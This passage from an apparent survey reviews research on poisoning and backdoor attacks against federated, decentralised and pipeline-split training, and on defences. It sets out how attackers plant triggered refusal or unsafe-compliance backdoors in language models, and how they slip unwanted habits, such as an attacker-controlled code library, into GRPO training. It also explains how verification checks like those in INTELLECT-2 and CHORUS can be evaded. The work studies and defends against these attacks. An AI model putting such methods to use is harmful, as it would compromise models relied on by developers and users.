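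The server also cannot take a median, calculate Krum's distances or shrink an oversized update, since all of these require the individual values. In the example with ten participants, it would receive a total of −80. The developer might suspect a problem but could not tell who had caused it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called it a difficult open problem to build a check for abnormal updates into the encryption.

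### Eight participants among 80,000

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a participant can plant a backdoor in the shared model through the update he submits. He trains a copy of the model on both the normal task and the backdoor, then enlarges his update so that the backdoor survives averaging. This is easiest late in training, when the honest updates are small and mostly cancel out.

They tried this on image classification and word prediction. For image classification, they divided CIFAR-10 among 100 participants, with ten taking part in each round. The backdoored network classified cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or a racing stripe, as birds. For word prediction, they treated 83,293 Reddit users as participants, with 100 in each round, and the backdoored network completed a certain sentence with a word the attacker chose. An attacker doesn't have to alter the inputs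 for either backdoor, since other people's photographs and sentences can activate it.

One dishonest participant inserted a backdoor in a single round. It worked almost 100% of the time immediately afterwards, then slowly faded as honest participants continued training. Even one of the weaker word backdoors lasted more than 20 rounds. Accuracy on the normal task did not change, so a held-out test would not have revealed the backdoor. A single round had no effect when the dishonest participant only poisoned his data and sent an ordinary update.

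An attacker who controls several participants has more chances of being picked by the server. In word prediction, controlling 0.01% of the participants, or about eight people, kept the backdoor working 50% of the time on average over 100 rounds, even though the server would pick one of them only about once in those rounds. Attackers who only poisoned their data needed about 2.5% of the participants for a similar effect. That is roughly 2,000 people, although the paper's introduction says 400. For images, an attacker controlling 1% of the participants did as well as one who controlled 20% but only poisoned their data.

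The image results depend on few pictures. CIFAR-10 contains between 12 and 30 cars with each feature, and the researchers kept only three of them for testing, rotated and cropped in 1,000 ways. The word experiments are closer to a real use of federated learning.

Backdoors inserted in the last tenth of training tended to last a long time, while those from the first rounds soon disappeared because honest participants' updates are large at that stage and overwrite them. One update could also insert ten word backdoors that each worked at least 90% of the time, while lowering accuracy on the normal task by less than one percentage point.

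Robust aggregation helped in some cases. Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that median aggregation protects against an enlarged update, but object that it makes the model less accurate. Krum made the attack easier because the server adopts a single participant's model instead of averaging several. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who knows how the server checks for abnormal updates can often make a malicious update look normal.

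Their last test examined a method for protecting privacy, in which the server limits the size of each update and adds noise to the average. With 1,000 participants in a round, 50 of them dishonest, the backdoor still worked for some sentences. But for five of the ten sentences they tried, the attacker needed a larger update than the limit allowed. Stricter limits and more noise stopped the attack but made the model much worse at its normal task.

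### What an attacker would need in a real system

Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that much of the research on poisoned federated learning assumes unrealistically powerful attackers. Some of the strongest published attacks require control of up to 25% of the participants. For Gboard, which had about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. They therefore tested much smaller shares, using both existing attacks and stronger ones of their own. These are the accuracies with plain averaging:

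| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of participants poison their data | 0.01% of participants manipulate their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. The data-poisoning results fit that conclusion well, but a loss of nine or ten points when an attacker controls one participant in 10,000 is hardly robust. The better argument is that controlling even 0.01% of a billion phones would require the attacker to run altered training software on 100,000 of them.

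Simple defences prevented most of the loss in accuracy. With robust aggregation, attacks by 1% of the participants lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Norm bounding worked about as well as the more elaborate rules. Limiting how much data each participant may contribute was also very effective against poisoned data, because the attackers needed large amounts of it.

This only partly answers Bagdasaryan and colleagues, because Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that reduce accuracy on all inputs. Honest participants' updates counteract such attacks by training the model on the same task the attacks disrupt. Their updates oppose a backdoor much less, because the inputs it affects may rarely occur in their data, and the developer does not see accuracy fall. But norm bounding, which limits the size of each update, should make the single-round attack much harder. In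 a round with 1,000 participants, one of them can move the average by at most a thousandth of the limit. An attacker with many phones could still add up small contributions over many rounds.

Two of the four researchers who wrote the reply worked at Google, which operates Gboard. They probably know production systems better than most, but they also had a stake in the answer.

Researchers have continued to argue about whether backdoor attacks work in federated learning. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences in federated learning, cites both *Can you really backdoor federated learning?* and *Attack of the tails: Yes, you really can backdoor federated learning*. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) takes a middle position. It describes replacing the shared model near the end of training as highly effective but less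 realistic, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade over later rounds.

Federated learning among banks or hospitals involves at most about a hundred participants, each with more influence. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned data had no effect there, even with plain averaging. They also think such participants are unlikely to manipulate their updates, because they sign contracts and have professionals maintain their software. That is a reasonable judgement about banks, but not an experimental result, and it would not cover a bank whose computers someone else had broken into.

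### Neighbours that test each other's adapters

Small groups of organisations may also want to fine-tune a language model together without a central server. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16 such organisations. Each trained an adapter on its own data for a model with 7 or 8 billion weights. After each of 24 rounds, it exchanged adapters with three neighbours and averaged theirs with its own. A dishonest neighbour's adapter therefore makes up a quarter of the average, a far larger share than one phone contributes among a hundred.

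One of the 16 participants poisoned 15% or 30% of its own training examples so that its model refused any request containing a trigger. Its three neighbours never trained on a poisoned example, but by the end their models refused between 48% and 63% of triggered requests on average. The backdoor also spread from them to their own neighbours. In the setting the researchers tracked round by round, the refusal rate stayed near normal for about ten rounds and then climbed steeply, so testing the models during those early rounds would have shown little sign of the backdoor.

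A participant in this system receives only three adapters, too few for a reliable median. In CHORUS, Biswas and colleagues' defence, the receiver instead checks how each adapter behaves by adding it to the base model and running two tests.

In the first test, the receiver picks a random word and shows the model a few example requests with answers, including one request that contains the word and is refused. The receiver then asks the model a new, harmless question containing the same word. A model with a refusal backdoor is much more likely to copy the refusal than a clean model, even though the word is not the attacker's trigger. The receivers share their scores and reject the adapter if most of them saw refusals in more than 25% of their trials.

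The second test looks for a refusal sentence that the model has memorised. The receivers collect sentences that the suspect model tends to produce, then measure how much more probable each sentence $y$ becomes when it appears among the examples. Let $\Delta(\theta, y)$ be the average gain in log-probability per token for a model with adapter $\theta$. The receiver compares the sender's adapter with its own:

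$$r(y) = \frac{\Delta(\theta_{\text{sender}}, y)}{\Delta(\theta_{\text{receiver}}, y)}.$$

If neither model has memorised the sentence, both gain about equally from the example and the ratio is near 1. A backdoored model already gives its refusal a high probability, so the example adds little and the ratio is near 0. In Biswas and colleagues' runs, the attackers' ratios never exceeded 0.024 and honest participants' ratios never fell below 0.110. CHORUS rejects an adapter if the ratio is below 0.1.

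On their own, the two tests caught 90.3% and 91.8% of the attacker's adapters in the main setting. Together they caught all of them in every setting. The table compares CHORUS with AlignIns, an earlier filter that looks for adapters whose weights differ from the others':

| Model and training data | Triggered refusals, no defence | With AlignIns | With CHORUS | Honest adapters rejected by AlignIns | Honest adapters rejected by CHORUS |
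|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, Alpaca | 48.2% | 23.0% | 1.9% | 37.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama-2 7B, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 35.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.7% | 4.7% |

The refusal rates are averages over the attacker's three neighbours. With CHORUS, they were within 0.6 percentage points of those in a system given the attacker's identity. AlignIns also stopped most of the backdoors, but it rejected about a third of the honest adapters, because it always searches for outliers, and honest participants with different data produce outliers too.

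CHORUS makes each round take three to four times as long. It also depends on most of each participant's neighbours being honest, so a participant with three neighbours can have at most one attacker among them. The researchers tested up to three attackers but placed them so that this condition held. In a larger network where a tenth of the participants were dishonest and randomly placed, about 2.8% of participants with three neighbours would have two or more dishonest ones.

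The defence is also specific to refusals. Both tests look for a known kind of behaviour, and the second needs a fixed sentence to search for, as did the search that won TrojAI's round for language models. Detecting a backdoor that made the model recommend a product or write insecure code would require different tests, and CHORUS does not show whether they would work as well. When an attacker trained its adapter to evade the first test, that test missed it in a later round, but the second still caught it.

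### A participant who holds a quarter of the model

Some language models are too large for one participant's computer, so a group can split the model into stages of several layers each. The first participant turns the text into numbers and runs them through his layers, and each of the others continues from the previous one's output. A participant in the middle receives numbers, never the text, and updates his own layers.

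Until recently, the known attack on this arrangement was for a dishonest participant to send corrupted numbers to his neighbours. This damaged the whole model, and the others could notice it by watching the training error. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, asked whether a participant holding a middle stage could plant a backdoor instead.

The experiment split a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights into four stages of four layers each, and the attacker controlled the second stage. The group was fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance. The attacker could not change the training data or the other 12 layers, but wanted the model to answer unsafe requests, such as requests for help making malware, whenever they contained the attacker's trigger.

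The attack barely changed the model's validation loss, its average error on financial conversations kept out of training. The backdoored model complied with 94% of unsafe requests containing the trigger, as judged by another language model. The model without a backdoor complied with about 20%, so honest fine-tuning had already weakened the safety training somewhat, and the attack added about 74 percentage points.

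Ersoy and colleagues then trained the finished model to refuse harmful requests, as a careful developer might before release. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the unsafe prompts. This training did defeat a simpler version of the attack, so it is a useful precaution but not a reliable one. In some studies of poisoned pretraining and fine-tuning data, by contrast, clean training that addressed the unwanted behaviour removed most or all of the backdoor.

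Robust aggregation doesn't apply when only one participant holds each stage, because there are no other copies of that stage's layers to compare. The group could give each stage to several participants and compare their results, which would mean repeating the work. Participants could instead provide cryptographic proofs that they had updated their layers correctly, but such proofs still take too much computation for full training of language models. Ersoy and colleagues did not test any defence.

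The attacker must have the original model and know which layers he will receive. In an open project, he can easily get the model because everyone starts from a public one, and he could prepare in advance for each set of layers he might receive. The experiment used a small model in which the attacker held a quarter of the layers. It is unknown whether one participant among 50 could do the same to a much larger model.

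### Correct answers with unwanted content

Reinforcement learning is easier to share than other kinds of training, because participants can exchange short texts instead of weights. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each a reward, typically 1 if the final answer is right and the format is correct, and 0 otherwise. Each answer then gets an advantage,

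$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

A dishonest participant can exploit this, because the model learns everything in a correct answer, including unwanted content that the program does not check. Suppose a group has 12 answers, three from each of four participants. All three of the dishonest participant's answers are correct, but only three of the nine honest ones are. The mean and standard deviation are then both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1. Half of the answers that the model learns to imitate are therefore his, although he wrote only a quarter of the 12.

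Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this with small models of 1.5 billion weights, usually with one dishonest participant in four. They tried to teach the honest participants' models four habits, none of which needed a trigger:

| Unwanted habit | Result in the honest participants' models |
|---|---|
| Inserting an irrelevant phrase in solutions to maths problems | Almost 100% of answers after about 40 training steps |
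| Making a particular arithmetic mistake | About 90% |
| Using an unnecessary code library that the attacker could control | Over 50% |
| Writing needlessly long answers | Answers more than twice as long |

The code library is the most worrying of these, because its owner could add malicious code after the developer had released the model. Checking the programs' results before then would reveal nothing. Keeping the correct answers secret from the participants did not prevent the attacks the researchers tried, because a model in training can often predict those answers.

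How the work was divided affected how many dishonest participants the attack needed. When everyone answered the same problems, the attack failed if the attacker wrote only a very small share of the answers. When each participant chose problems and wrote all the answers to them, reducing the attacker's share did little to weaken the attack. The attacker also needed to choose the problems in order to teach the arithmetic mistake, since he had to find ones in which it could arise.

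Blagoev and colleagues proposed two defences. The first requires all participants to have identical models. Each participant runs the answers they receive through their own copy and rejects any answer containing a token that is not among the model's 50 most likely at that point. This check takes little computation. It stopped the irrelevant phrase and the code library, but not the arithmetic mistake, because the wrong number was among the 50 most likely tokens.

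The second defence is a judge, a separate language model that reads each answer and removes the reward if it finds anything wrong or irrelevant. With a judge of 14 billion weights, the honest models never learned to use the phrase or the library. The arithmetic mistake spread among them for about 50 steps before they unlearned it. But the judge rejected about a quarter of correct, honest solutions from the original dataset. A larger judge, with 32 billion weights, accepted 96% of the honest solutions but let through 37% of the solutions containing the irrelevant phrase.

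Neither defence stopped the long answers, because they were correct and came from the model itself. The researchers suggest limiting answer length to suit the task. They did not test attackers who try to deceive the judge, so these results are probably optimistic.

### What INTELLECT-2 checked

In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect reported on a reinforcement-learning run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a model with 32 billion weights over about two weeks on 285,000 problems in mathematics and programming. Volunteers' computers generated attempted solutions, which took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training itself. Prime Intellect's own computers checked the solutions and updated the weights.

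This division of labour rules out much of what Bagdasaryan and colleagues and Ersoy and colleagues did, because the volunteers never send a model update or hold part of the model in training. They can influence it only through the attempts they submit. These were the main checks on those attempts:

| Check | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| The volunteer commits to the model's internal values, and a trusted computer recalculates them | Use of a different, altered or compressed model |
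| The probabilities of the chosen tokens have the expected distribution | Text that a smaller model wrote |
| The answer reaches the maximum length or ends at a point where the model gave ending a probability above 0.1 | Answers cut short to save computation |
| A fixed formula determines which problems each volunteer gets | Picking easy or already solved problems |
| Rewards and other reported numbers lie within set limits | Impossible values |
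| The file has the right format | Files that would crash the training program |

The first check, TOPLOC, is the most original. While the model writes, the volunteer's computer records a short code for the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A trusted computer later runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the values. It can process the whole text at once instead of token by token, so checking is up to 100 times faster than writing. The comparison allows for small differences in the values produced by different kinds of graphics processor, and recording the codes slows the volunteers' computers by only about 1%.

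Matching internal values do not show that the model generated the text, because it could have processed text from another source and produced the same values. The check on token probabilities covers this case, because the large model assigns unexpectedly low probabilities to many of the tokens in an answer that a smaller model generated.

Prime Intellect rejected any file that failed, penalised the volunteer who sent it and removed them from the run. The trusted computers checked only a random part of the submitted data, and usually finished within a minute. If they checked one submission in ten, a volunteer who faked 50 would have about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection, so regular cheating would be a poor way to save computing time. A volunteer who submitted a single poisoned attempt would escape detection 90% of the time, but that attempt would have little influence because each round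 used 4,096 of them.

These checks were designed mainly against volunteers who want credit for work they haven't done, but they would probably also stop some of the attacks in *Hail to the Thief*. An irrelevant phrase or an unfamiliar code library contains tokens that the model would rarely choose, and volunteers who can't choose their problems can't look for ones that suit a particular mistake. Training also gave one point for a right answer and deducted 0.3 points for every 1,000 tokens by which an answer missed the requested length. Jaghouar and colleagues added this penalty to let users control the length of the model's reasoning, but it should also make the model less likely to learn to give needlessly long answers. They did not report a test with deliberate poisoners, so the effects on poisoning described here are conjecture.

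The reported rewards are a more obvious gap. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so a volunteer who claimed 1 for a wrong answer would be within the permitted limits. The developers could recalculate the reward for a mathematics problem with little computation, because they know the answer. For a programming problem, they would have to run the submitted program against the problem's tests, which the volunteers' computers did in INTELLECT-2.

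Unwanted content in an otherwise correct answer is harder to exclude. If the model might plausibly have written the content, the internal values match, the probabilities look normal and the reward is deserved. Blagoev and colleagues point out that exact reproducibility would solve most of this problem. If every computer gave identical results and the random numbers behind each answer were public, a checker could regenerate the answer and reject it if a single token differed. The volunteers would then have no influence over the text. Users of the finished model would still have to trust Prime Intellect's own computers, which updated the weights.
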